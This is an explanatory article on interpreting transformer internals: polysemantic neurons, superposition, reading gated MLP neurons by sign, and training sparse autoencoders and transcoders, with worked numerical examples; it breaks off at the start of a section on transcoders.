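# Interpreting the internal features of transformers: neurons, sparse autoencoder features and layers designed to be readable

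## What a feature is and why one neuron may carry several

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models, including ChatGPT and Claude. It takes in a text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of that text. It computes these probabilities by passing long lists of numbers, called activations, through dozens of layers. Engineers choose a transformer's layout and training procedure, but training sets the weights, which determine what each activation represents. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a model's weights and activations produce its output. Researchers usually start by splitting the activations into units that a person can examine one at a time, but they disagree about which units to use. The obvious candidate is the neuron, a single number inside a layer, but many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

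### The parts of a transformer

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of $d$ numbers for each one. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write layer $\ell$ as two additions:

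$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The formulas leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Each step only adds to the vector, so the final vector equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP layers. An analyst can therefore ask how much each component contributed. A last matrix turns the final vector into one score per token in the vocabulary.

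Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads, and each head computes a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector at every position. The weight that position $t$ gives to position $t'$ is

$$A_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}_{t'}\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

where the softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. The head adds up the value vectors with these weights, maps the sum back to $d$ numbers and adds it to the residual stream at $t$.

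The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward layer) works on each position separately. In its plain form it computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{up}}x + b_{\text{up}}) + b_{\text{down}}$$

$W_{\text{up}}$ expands the vector, typically to four times as many entries. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately; the classic choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. $W_{\text{down}}$ shrinks the result back to $d$ numbers. The neurons are the entries of the expanded vector after the nonlinearity.

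Most current models, Llama 3 among them, have a gated MLP instead. It multiplies two projections of the input entry by entry:

$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}x), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,a$$

Swish, $z$ times the sigmoid of $z$, is a smooth function similar to ReLU. A ReLU neuron's activation never goes below zero, but a gated neuron's can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, because the up projection can have either sign. Someone who collects only the texts with the highest activations may therefore miss half of a gated neuron's behaviour.

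### The MLP output as a sum of value vectors

The plain formula has a second reading, which Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, worked out for trained language models. Take row $i$ of $W_{\text{up}}$ and call it the key $k_i$; take column $i$ of $W_{\text{down}}$ and call it the value $v_i$. (These have nothing to do with the keys and values of attention.) Leaving out the inner bias, the layer's output is then

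$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i + b$$

Each neuron has an input side, the key, and an output side, the value. The key is a template, and its dot product with the current residual stream measures how well the stream matches it. The value is a fixed vector that the layer adds to the stream in proportion to the match, with the neuron's activation as the coefficient. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, write the gated layer in the same way, except that the coefficient is the product of the gate and the up projection instead of a single rectified dot product.

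The sum usually has many terms. In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied, with 4,096 neurons per layer, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. They also converted each value vector into a ranking of possible next tokens. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every value vector in it. A correct reading of one neuron's value vector is therefore not enough to tell what the layer did.

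### Why neuron axes are special and residual-stream axes are not

The same reading is not justified for every list of numbers in the model. In the residual stream, there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a thought experiment for word embeddings that also applies here. Suppose someone rotates every vector in the residual stream and adjusts each matrix that takes the stream as input so that it undoes the rotation. Setting normalisation aside, the new model gives the same output as the old one on every text, but coordinate 17 now holds a different mixture of information. Nothing in the computation made the old coordinate 17 special, which is what it means to say that the residual stream has no privileged basis.

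The same trick fails inside the MLP, because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The results differ, so rotating the MLP's coordinates changes the function it computes. The neuron axes therefore form a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture singles them out and somewhat encourages meaningful properties to align with them during training. Elhage and colleagues add that this alignment isn't guaranteed, but the privileged basis makes it sensible to ask what a coordinate means.

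It therefore makes sense to measure neurons before the MLP's down-projection, $W_{\text{down}}$, because its output is again a vector of length $d$ without special axes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier comparisons used coordinates of this output as their "neurons", and that activations before the down-projection explain the model's behaviour much better with far fewer units.

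### Neurons that respond to several things

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, one of which fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while a neuron that responds to a single thing is called monosemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation in machine learning to work on image networks from 2016, a year before the transformer was introduced. Neuroscientists call a similar phenomenon mixed selectivity.

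The definition depends on what counts as unrelated, which is less clear than the Korean example suggests. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, asked how often a neuron that seems to combine two concepts is responding to one word with two meanings, such as "bank". For 407 ambiguous words, they compared pairs of sentences that shared the word but not its meaning with pairs that shared the meaning but not the word. In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the shared word produced more overlap between the active neurons than the shared meaning did. About 57% of the input pairs that led to a neuron being classified as polysemantic shared a word form. They built the data from ambiguous words, so this figure doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary text, but it means a raw count of polysemantic neurons is likely too high.

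Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a neuron is polysemantic only if changing its activation also changes the model's behaviour with respect to both concepts.

### Superposition

A feature here is a property of the input that the model represents. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to each other, but if a small overlap is allowed, the number of directions grows exponentially with $d$.

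A case with three features and two dimensions shows how this works. Give each feature a direction of length one, with 120 degrees between any two:

$$w_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The vector $h = x_1w_1 + x_2w_2 + x_3w_3$ stores the feature values $x_1, x_2, x_3$ as a weighted sum of the directions. The dot product $w_i \cdot h$ reads feature $i$ back. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others.

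When only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two unwanted numbers are interference. A ReLU on the readouts sets both to zero and leaves the correct answer. When two features are active the method breaks down:

| Stored values | Readouts | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
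| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Two equally strong features are each recovered at half strength. If one is less than half as strong as the other, the weaker one disappears. Three equally strong features cancel exactly, leaving the same vector as if none were present.

This trade-off is more worthwhile when the features are rare. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then 99% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one, and the readout is nearly always right. If each is active on half of inputs, 57% of such inputs have two or three.

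Elhage and colleagues showed that training alone produces such arrangements. Their toy model compresses a vector of artificial features $x$ into $h = Wx$ and reconstructs it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$. Without the ReLU, interference of either sign adds to the error, and the model keeps only the most important features, as many as it has dimensions. With the ReLU, negative interference adds no error as long as only one feature is active at a time. As the features became sparser, models with two dimensions went from storing two features at right angles to four in opposite pairs, and then five in a pentagon.

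In the pentagon, unlike the three-feature example, neighbouring directions are only 72 degrees apart and interfere by about +0.31, which a ReLU lets through. A bias of −0.31 before the ReLU removes this interference but also shrinks the true readout from 1 to 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), quantifies how much the nonlinearity matters. With two features in one dimension, a ReLU readout recovers almost all of the variation in both as they become rarer, while no linear readout recovers more than half.

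When a layer's neurons store features in superposition, some neurons must be polysemantic because there are more features than neurons. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, a layer with two neurons can store two features along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). These directions are at right angles, so the features do not interfere, yet both neurons respond to both features.

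Bricken and colleagues found that the training objective can also make a neuron polysemantic. For example, a model might have a single neuron, either on or off, with which to predict the next token in four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but must otherwise split its prediction evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. They concluded that forcing a network to use few neurons at a time would not by itself make those neurons readable, and reported that their own attempts had failed in this way.

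The evidence for superposition in large language models is therefore still indirect. Barez and colleagues call superposition a hypothesis because polysemantic neurons can have other causes, and because methods for separating features can return readable ones even where there is no superposition. They are similarly cautious about the underlying assumption that a feature is a direction. This assumption holds well for many concepts but has documented exceptions, including features that several interacting subspaces carry together.

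### What "feature" and "interpretable" can mean

The word "feature" has so far meant a property of the input, such as "this text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge". In the same literature it can also mean a direction in activation space, along which activations move when the bridge comes up, or a unit of a dictionary, the long list of directions that researchers obtain by training a separate network on the activations. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe the confusion between property and direction using philosophers' general terms for representations, in which the property is the content and the internal component is its vehicle. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also includes single neurons and the nodes of circuits among the word's meanings.

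In practice, these senses of "feature" don't always pick out the same things. A larger dictionary may have several units where a smaller one has one, even though the model is the same. Researchers have no agreed way to decide which version is right, and Williams and colleagues doubt that a single correct decomposition exists. So the claim that a model has 100,000 features may describe the model or a setting the analyst chose.

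"Interpretable" is used just as loosely. In the weakest sense, a unit is interpretable if a person can label it after looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. A stronger sense requires the label to predict where the unit fires on new text. An AutoInterp score measures this by having a language model make the predictions. Ait Hou and Hwa describe a unit from a dictionary for the small model GPT-2 that meets the first standard but barely meets the second. Its published label is "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", but it fires on 47.5% of all inputs, including words like "church", "kick" and "cell".

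The strongest sense is that the unit explains behaviour, meaning that changing its activation changes the output as one would expect from its label. A good label does not establish this because, as Shi and colleagues note, the network may not use a feature that people can describe well. Bricken and colleagues require all of this, and also require that the units together account for a significant part of what the layer does. Otherwise, a few hundred clear units could leave most of the layer's computation unexplained.

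### Three places to get units

Neurons are already part of the model, so they need no extra training. Their weighted value vectors sum exactly to the layer's output. However, their number is fixed, and some are polysemantic.

Learned features are the hidden units of a second network, trained after the model is finished. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the model's activations from a few active units, and a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. The analyst chooses the number of units, so Bricken and colleagues could train sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on the same 512 neurons. The second network only approximates the original activations, and whatever it fails to capture stays unexplained.

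The remaining approach is to change the model by building in layers intended to be readable from the start. Some designs let only a few neurons or groups of neurons act on each token, some set most of the weights to zero, and some tie units to named concepts during training. Like neurons, these units are part of the model's actual computation. But a designed model is trained separately from the ordinary transformer it replaces and often differs from it in skill, so a comparison between the two has to separate the effect of the design from the effects of any other differences.

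## Reading the model's own neurons

To use neurons as features, an analyst runs the model on many texts, records every neuron's activation at every token, and reads the passages where a given neuron was most active. The main difficulty is choosing which numbers to record and which passages to read.

The activations to record are those before the down-projection. TransformerLens, an interpretability library, calls them `hook_post`. When Arora and colleagues used the MLP output instead, they needed about 100 times as many units to account for the same behaviour.

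Raw activations are hard to read even when they are taken from the right place in the model. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 9,216 neurons in each of its 26 layers. In the exploratory post *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, these neurons exceeded the activation threshold on 10–25% of tokens, some with positive and some with negative values, and most showed no recognisable pattern. The analyst therefore has to separate positive from negative activations and discard the weaker ones before trying to interpret them.

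### Splitting each neuron by sign

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) treats each gated neuron as two units, one for its positive activations and one for its negative ones. For an input $x$, the neuron's activation is $a = \sigma(g)\,u$, where $g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$, $u = w_{\text{up}} \cdot x$, and $\sigma$ is the Swish function or the similar GELU. The vectors $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{up}}$ are the neuron's rows in the two input matrices. Most values of $a$ lie near zero, with long tails on both sides. In both tails $g$ is usually positive, so $u$ determines the sign of $a$.

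When $g$ is large and positive, $\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$, so the activation is close to a plain product:

$$a \approx g\,u = \tfrac14\left[\big((w_{\text{up}}+w_{\text{gate}})\cdot x\big)^2 - \big((w_{\text{up}}-w_{\text{gate}})\cdot x\big)^2\right]$$

A strong positive activation therefore requires a good match with the sum of the two rows and a poor match with their difference. A strong negative activation requires the reverse. Shabalin and Piotrowski reach the same result through the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the activation fastest:

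$$\nabla_x a \approx u\,w_{\text{gate}} + g\,w_{\text{up}}$$

If $u$ and $g$ are about equal, this points along $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$. If $u$ is about $-g$, it points along $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$. When the activation is negative, however, raising it brings it back towards zero. The template for the negative unit should therefore be the opposite direction, $w_{\text{gate}} - w_{\text{up}}$, which makes the activation more strongly negative.

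Take a Swish neuron with two inputs, gate row (1, 0) and up row (0, 1). The inputs below all have the same length.

| Input | $g$ | $u$ | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 8.57 |
| (3, −3) | 3 | −3 | −8.57 |
| (4.24, 0) | 4.24 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 4.24) | 0 | 4.24 | 0 |
| (−3, 3) | −3 | 3 | −0.43 |
| (−3, −3) | −3 | −3 | 0.43 |

The neuron outputs zero when an input matches one row perfectly and the other not at all. It responds most positively to the sum of the gate and up rows, (1, 1), adding 8.57 times its value vector to the layer's output. It responds most negatively to the gate row minus the up row, (1, −1), subtracting the same amount.

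The single direction is an approximation that depends on $g$ and $u$ having similar sizes. At $(g, u) = (3, 3)$, the exact gradient is (3.26, 2.86), about four degrees away from the sum of the rows. At (1, 4), it is (3.71, 0.73), 34 degrees away. Shabalin and Piotrowski checked 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B and found that the average direction at high activations roughly matched the prediction.

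They also found that the positive and negative directions are nearly at right angles. (The dot product of the sum and the difference is $|w_{\text{up}}|^2 - |w_{\text{gate}}|^2$, which is close to zero when the two rows have similar lengths.) A label for one sign therefore gives no information about the other, so Arora and colleagues include the sign in each neuron's name. For example, L19/N2520− is the negative side of neuron 2520 in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, and they connect that side with Washington, D.C.

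The last two rows of the table show a case that two units per neuron do not cover. When $g$ is negative, Swish returns a small negative number instead of zero, so the neuron still has a weak effect. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a tool for inspecting gated neurons, lists the 16 strongest examples from 20 million tokens for each of the four sign combinations of $g$ and $u$. One neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B has an output weight close to the token "again". Its strongest positive activations fall on unrelated tokens such as "door" and the end of "volcanoes". When $g$ and $u$ are both negative, the activation is also positive but much weaker, and "again" is often the correct next token, for example after "once". A search for the largest positive activations would miss this pattern, which is the most readable part of the neuron's behaviour.

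### Keeping the top K and collecting examples

Shabalin and Piotrowski next keep the $K$ activations with the largest absolute values at each token and set the others to zero. They recommend a $K$ of about 50 to 64 per layer. In Gemma 3 4B, 64 is 0.6% of the 10,240 neurons in each layer. A single fixed cut-off would not suit every layer because the scale of activations changes with depth. In the Qwen 3 models, the smallest activation kept grows about tenfold from the early layers to the late ones.

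Keeping only the top $K$ neurons loses part of the layer's output. In Gemma 3 4B, their sum was a worse estimate of the MLP output than the average output, probably because Gemma 3 has an extra normalisation step after the MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski had to train a linear map on the reduced output before the model predicted well with it. A thresholded layer may therefore need some training before it can replace the original.

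An analyst studying one prediction can also filter neurons by estimated influence, calculated by multiplying each neuron's activation by the gradient of the target token's score. In *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, neurons ranked highly by a variant of this measure had sharper peaks, averaging 7.95 standard deviations above or below their typical level, compared with 4.13 for all neurons. This is only weak evidence that influential neurons are easier to read, because the selected group varied widely (a standard deviation of 11.62) and the work took about 20 hours on one model.

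The last step is to collect passages for each signed unit. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran 10 million tokens through the model and cut out windows of up to 40 tokens around each peak. They took one set from the ten strongest passages. For the other, they sorted all the stored passages by peak activation, divided them into ten equal groups and drew one from each. The first few positions of a text can produce extreme activations unrelated to its content, so they should be left out. A single repetitive document can also fill the list, so Gerstner and Schütze allow each text only one place in it.

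### What the weights show without any text

Multiplying a neuron's value vector by the model's last matrix gives a score for each token in the vocabulary, which Geva and colleagues used to rank tokens. The scores estimate which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. For neuron 7312 in layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B, the highest-scoring tokens are forms of "apologize" and "apology", and the passages that activate the neuron most strongly contain the same words. A negative activation reverses the effect, making the lowest-scoring tokens more likely.

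This projection covers only the direct path from a neuron to the output, and it leaves out normalisation, the size of the activation and everything later layers do with the result. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) examined every neuron in 405-million-parameter models they had trained. Most of the neurons acted through later layers, and the few that changed the next-token scores directly were mostly in the last layers. A meaningless token list for an early neuron is therefore not evidence that the neuron is uninterpretable.

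The weights also show how a neuron's output relates to its input. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, computed the cosine similarity between each neuron's output weights and its two input rows in 12 gated models. This similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. With a threshold of 0.5, they sorted neurons into six classes:

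| | Gate row aligned with output (either sign) | Gate row unrelated to output |
|---|---|---|
| Up row similar to output | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Up row opposite to output | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Up row unrelated to output | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

An enrichment neuron strengthens the direction that activates it, and a depletion neuron weakens the direction that activates it. In the conditional versions, the gate row responds to a different direction. For example, a conditional enrichment neuron might strengthen a prediction of "review" only when a verb is likely to come next. A proportional change neuron writes along its gate direction by an amount that the up row sets. An orthogonal output neuron writes a direction unlike either of its input directions.

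In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons write along a direction they also read, rising to 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. In all 12 models, enrichment dominates the early-middle layers, while the last layers tend towards depletion.

The class names can imply more than the weights show. One conditional enrichment neuron in OLMo-7B has gate and up rows that both resemble the token "well", so the gate row is not checking a separate condition. The neuron's strongest activation in the sample is on "Oh", where "well" comes next. Two rows can both resemble the same direction even when they are at right angles to each other, as in the worked example, where each has a similarity of 0.71 with it. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking, and it makes the neuron more selective. With identical rows (1, 0), the neuron would respond strongly to half of all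 input directions, but with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) it gives a strong positive response only in the quarter where both coordinates are positive. Gerstner and Schütze chose example neurons that were easy to interpret, and had not yet used ablation to test whether enrichment neurons do what the name implies.

The pattern also does not hold for every kind of MLP. In the ungated models of Oh and colleagues, 83.2% of neurons have an output pointing away from the input direction that activates them. They measured that direction as an average gradient over many tokens. For a gated neuron, the sign of this average can be reversed because the gate may be closed most of the time, with $\sigma(g)$ slightly below zero. It is safer to compare a gated neuron's input and output on the tokens where it is strongly active.

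### When the top examples mislead

The ten passages that activate a neuron most strongly often make it look more consistent than it is. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave Claude Haiku 4.5 ten passages from each of two neurons and asked which neuron an extra passage came from. It did about as well as with transcoder features when the passages were the strongest ones, but its accuracy fell noticeably when they came from across the range of activation strengths. A label written from the top ten may therefore fit the strongest activations but be wrong for most of the tokens on which the neuron fires.

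One of their cases shows what the wider range can contain. They asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red" and found three relevant neurons in layer 22, none of which stood for red alone. One responded to colour words, and another to similar-sounding tokens such as "red", "ted" and "teddy". The third, neuron 5039, fired on both "red" and "transparent". They mapped its 4,096 strongest activations and found separate groups, including red, transparent or clear, display, visible and redirect.

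To find such groups automatically, they took 50 random neurons from the same layer and described each strong activation by the other neurons' activations at that token. They then used k-means, a standard clustering method, to divide each neuron's activations into 16 groups. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched a new passage to the right one of two groups 93% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Its accuracy was 76% when it was given only the typical passages of the four other neurons closest to each group. A polysemantic neuron may therefore be readable when combined with a few of its neighbours. For example, neuron 5039 and the colour neuron together narrow the meaning down to red.

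These results do not show that a neuron has 16 meanings, because k-means returns as many groups as the analyst requests. Even a neuron that responded only to "red" could yield distinguishable groups for cars and wine. *DUNE* (2026), a method demonstrated on image models, uses a clustering algorithm that does not need the number of groups set in advance. It groups a neuron's activations by how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to them, on the assumption that different concepts reach the neuron through different units.

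In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) cluster descriptions of a neuron instead of its activations. A language model drafts a broad explanation from the passages that activate the neuron most strongly and splits it into single conditions, and an algorithm groups the conditions that are close in meaning. This gave 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Because the method starts from the strongest activations, the counts can miss meanings that appear only at weaker ones. The counts also depend on how finely the language model splits its explanation, so they are better for finding neurons that need several labels than for measuring how polysemantic a model is.

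### The fixed number of units

Analysts who read the neurons of the same model all study the same units, and Arora and colleagues point out that learned features are harder to follow through a model's training without extra computation. The drawback of neurons is that their number is fixed. Even after splitting by sign, a layer of Gemma 3 4B has only 20,480 units, far fewer than the number of specific phrases in a language.

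Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this with 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security" and "public health". For each pair, they searched the first six layers for the neuron that best separated texts containing the phrase from texts containing only one of its words. On average, the best neuron in a layer ranked a text with the phrase above one without it 85% to 89% of the time. Yet the passage that activated the neuron most strongly contained the phrase in almost none of the 1,500 cases, compared with 76% for transcoder features. With eight neurons per layer instead of one, the ranking was correct 98% to 99% of the time, which suggests that the layers carry information about these phrases even though no single neuron represents one.

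## Training sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a transcoder can have as many units as the hardware allows, so it isn't limited to the model's fixed number of neurons. To train one, the analyst chooses a layer, collects activations, sets the width and the sparsity, and then checks the result for several known faults.

### Choosing a layer and collecting activations

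Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on the neurons of a one-layer model. Most later projects use the residual stream, which is shorter than the MLP's hidden vector and so takes less compute to work with. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, read it halfway through Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features. They also reasoned that several layers may each write part of one feature, and that the residual stream contains the sum of those parts. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, read it five sixths of the way through GPT-4. They wanted a late layer with many features, but not one specialised in predicting the next token.

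The analyst then runs the model on text and records the activations. Bricken and colleagues took 250 token positions from each of 40 million passages and shuffled them, so that every training batch mixed many different texts. This gave them 10 billion vectors. They trained on 8 billion without repeating any, and found that avoiding repeats was important for good results.

Saving activations takes a lot of disk space. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a set of SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models, required about 110 petabytes. The alternative is to compute activations during training and keep only a small buffer. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) does this for the open model Qwen3-8B. It samples 512 positions from each text, mixes them in a buffer of 163,840 positions, draws 8,192 at random for each training step and refills the buffer.

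As with neurons, the analyst has to leave out the extreme activations at the start of a text, which can otherwise dominate the squared error. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) discards start-of-text tokens because they made training unstable, and the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) filters out all vectors of extreme length. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper for Google DeepMind's release, also divides the activations at each site by a fixed number so that their average squared length is one. Typical lengths differ by orders of magnitude between layers, so without this step the same penalty would be strong in one layer and negligible in another.

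### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE with $M$ hidden units turns an activation vector $x$ into $M$ unit activations $f$, and turns those back into an estimate $\hat x$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i\, d_i$$

Row $i$ of the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the template that unit $i$ compares with the input. Column $i$ of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $d_i$, is the direction that the unit adds to the estimate. The form is the same as the key-value reading of an MLP, with many more units. Training minimises

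$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i$$

averaged over the data. The squared error rewards an accurate reconstruction. The L1 penalty, which is the sum of the activations, rewards using few of them, and the analyst sets the trade-off with $\lambda$. Without the penalty, almost any large set of directions could rebuild $x$ perfectly, so a good reconstruction would be no evidence that the directions meant anything.

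This loss can be lowered without making the activations any sparser, because halving every activation and doubling every decoder column halves the penalty but leaves the estimate unchanged. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) prevent this in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* by keeping each decoder column at length one. Templeton and colleagues instead multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder column.

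Cunningham and colleagues also used one matrix for both the encoder and the decoder, reasoning that the direction used to detect a feature should be about the same as the direction used to write it. Bricken and colleagues found that separate matrices work better. With separate matrices, when several units write similar directions, their encoder rows tilt away from each other, so each unit fires less on inputs that should activate the others.

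### Why the L1 penalty shrinks activations

The three directions 120 degrees apart from the earlier superposition example show a side effect of the penalty. Suppose that training has found exactly the right decoder columns $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, and the input is $x = w_1 + w_2$. The correct activations are 1, 1 and 0. If the encoder gives the first two units the same activation $a$, the error vector is $(1-a)(w_1 + w_2)$. The sum $w_1 + w_2$ has length one, so the loss is

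$$\mathcal{L}(a) = (1-a)^2 + 2\lambda a$$

Its derivative, $-2(1-a) + 2\lambda$, is zero at $a = 1 - \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the numbers are:

| Activation $a$ | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The loss is lowest when both activations are 0.8, even though the true value is 1. Dividing by 0.8 afterwards would not correct this in general, because the amount of shrinkage depends on the input. When $w_1$ appears alone, the loss is $(1-a)^2 + \lambda a$ and the best activation is 0.9. A single feature of strength $s$ gets an activation of $s - \lambda/2$, so weak features lose a larger share of their strength, and those below $\lambda/2$ get an activation of zero.

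Gao and colleagues measured this effect in trained SAEs. They fixed the decoder and the set of active units, then searched for the activations that gave the best reconstruction. In SAEs with an L1 penalty, these activations were larger on average than the encoder's.

The example assumes that the encoder can output any value of $a$, but a real encoder has only one matrix and a ReLU. If the rows of the matrix are the three directions, the encoder outputs 0.5 for each feature in $w_1 + w_2$. Doubling the rows corrects these values to 1, but the encoder then outputs 2 when the input is $w_1$ alone. Slower algorithms could find the right values for both inputs, but Bricken and colleagues preferred the simple encoder, partly because a more powerful method might recover features that the model's layers cannot extract.

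### TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU

Newer SAEs avoid shrinkage by limiting how many units are active without penalising how strongly they fire. TopK drops the L1 term and, as in the earlier work on neurons, keeps only the $K$ largest activations on each token. In the example, the loss with $K = 2$ is $(1-a)^2$, which is lowest at the true value of 1. The analyst also chooses the L0 directly instead of searching for a suitable $\lambda$. When Gao and colleagues repeated their search on TopK SAEs, they found no systematic shrinkage. Correcting the activations of the L1 SAEs closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error, so shrinkage is not the only reason TopK does better.

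TopK uses the same number of units for a comma as for a complicated technical term. BatchTopK avoids this by applying the limit to a whole batch. With $K = 50$ and 4,096 tokens, it keeps the 204,800 largest activations in the batch, so one token may have 20 active units and another 90. An analyst who later runs the SAE on a single text has no batch across which to rank activations, so they need a fixed threshold instead.

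JumpReLU gives each unit a threshold $\theta_i$ from the start. It sets activations below the threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. In the earlier pentagon example, a threshold just above 0.31 would remove the interference as the bias did, but without shrinking the true readout. Google DeepMind (2024) used JumpReLU in the first Gemma Scope, for the Gemma 2 models, because it separates detecting a feature from estimating its strength.

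The penalty counts active units, and a tiny change to a unit's threshold usually leaves the count unchanged, so the ordinary gradient with respect to the threshold is zero. McDougall and colleagues instead use an approximate gradient based on activations close to the threshold. Their penalty grows with the squared distance from a target L0, and a further term discourages units that fire very often. A strong version of this term eliminated all units that were active on more than 10% of tokens.

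Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders with a sparsity penalty between the L1 sum of the activations and a count of the active units. When a unit's decoder column has length one, an activation of $f_i$ adds $\lambda \tanh(4f_i)$ to the loss. An activation of 0.1 adds 0.38λ, while activations of 0.5 and 1 add 0.96λ and 0.999λ, so shrinking a strong activation barely reduces the penalty.

Gao and colleagues found that raising $K$ well above its training value made the reconstruction worse. They solved this by training on the error at $K$ plus one eighth of the error at $4K$, although this made the result at $K$ slightly worse.

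### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

An SAE trained on an MLP's output shows what the layer wrote, but not how the layer computed it from its input. To trace a learned feature back through the MLP, an analyst would have to follow thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replace the MLP with a wider, sparser one that imitates it:

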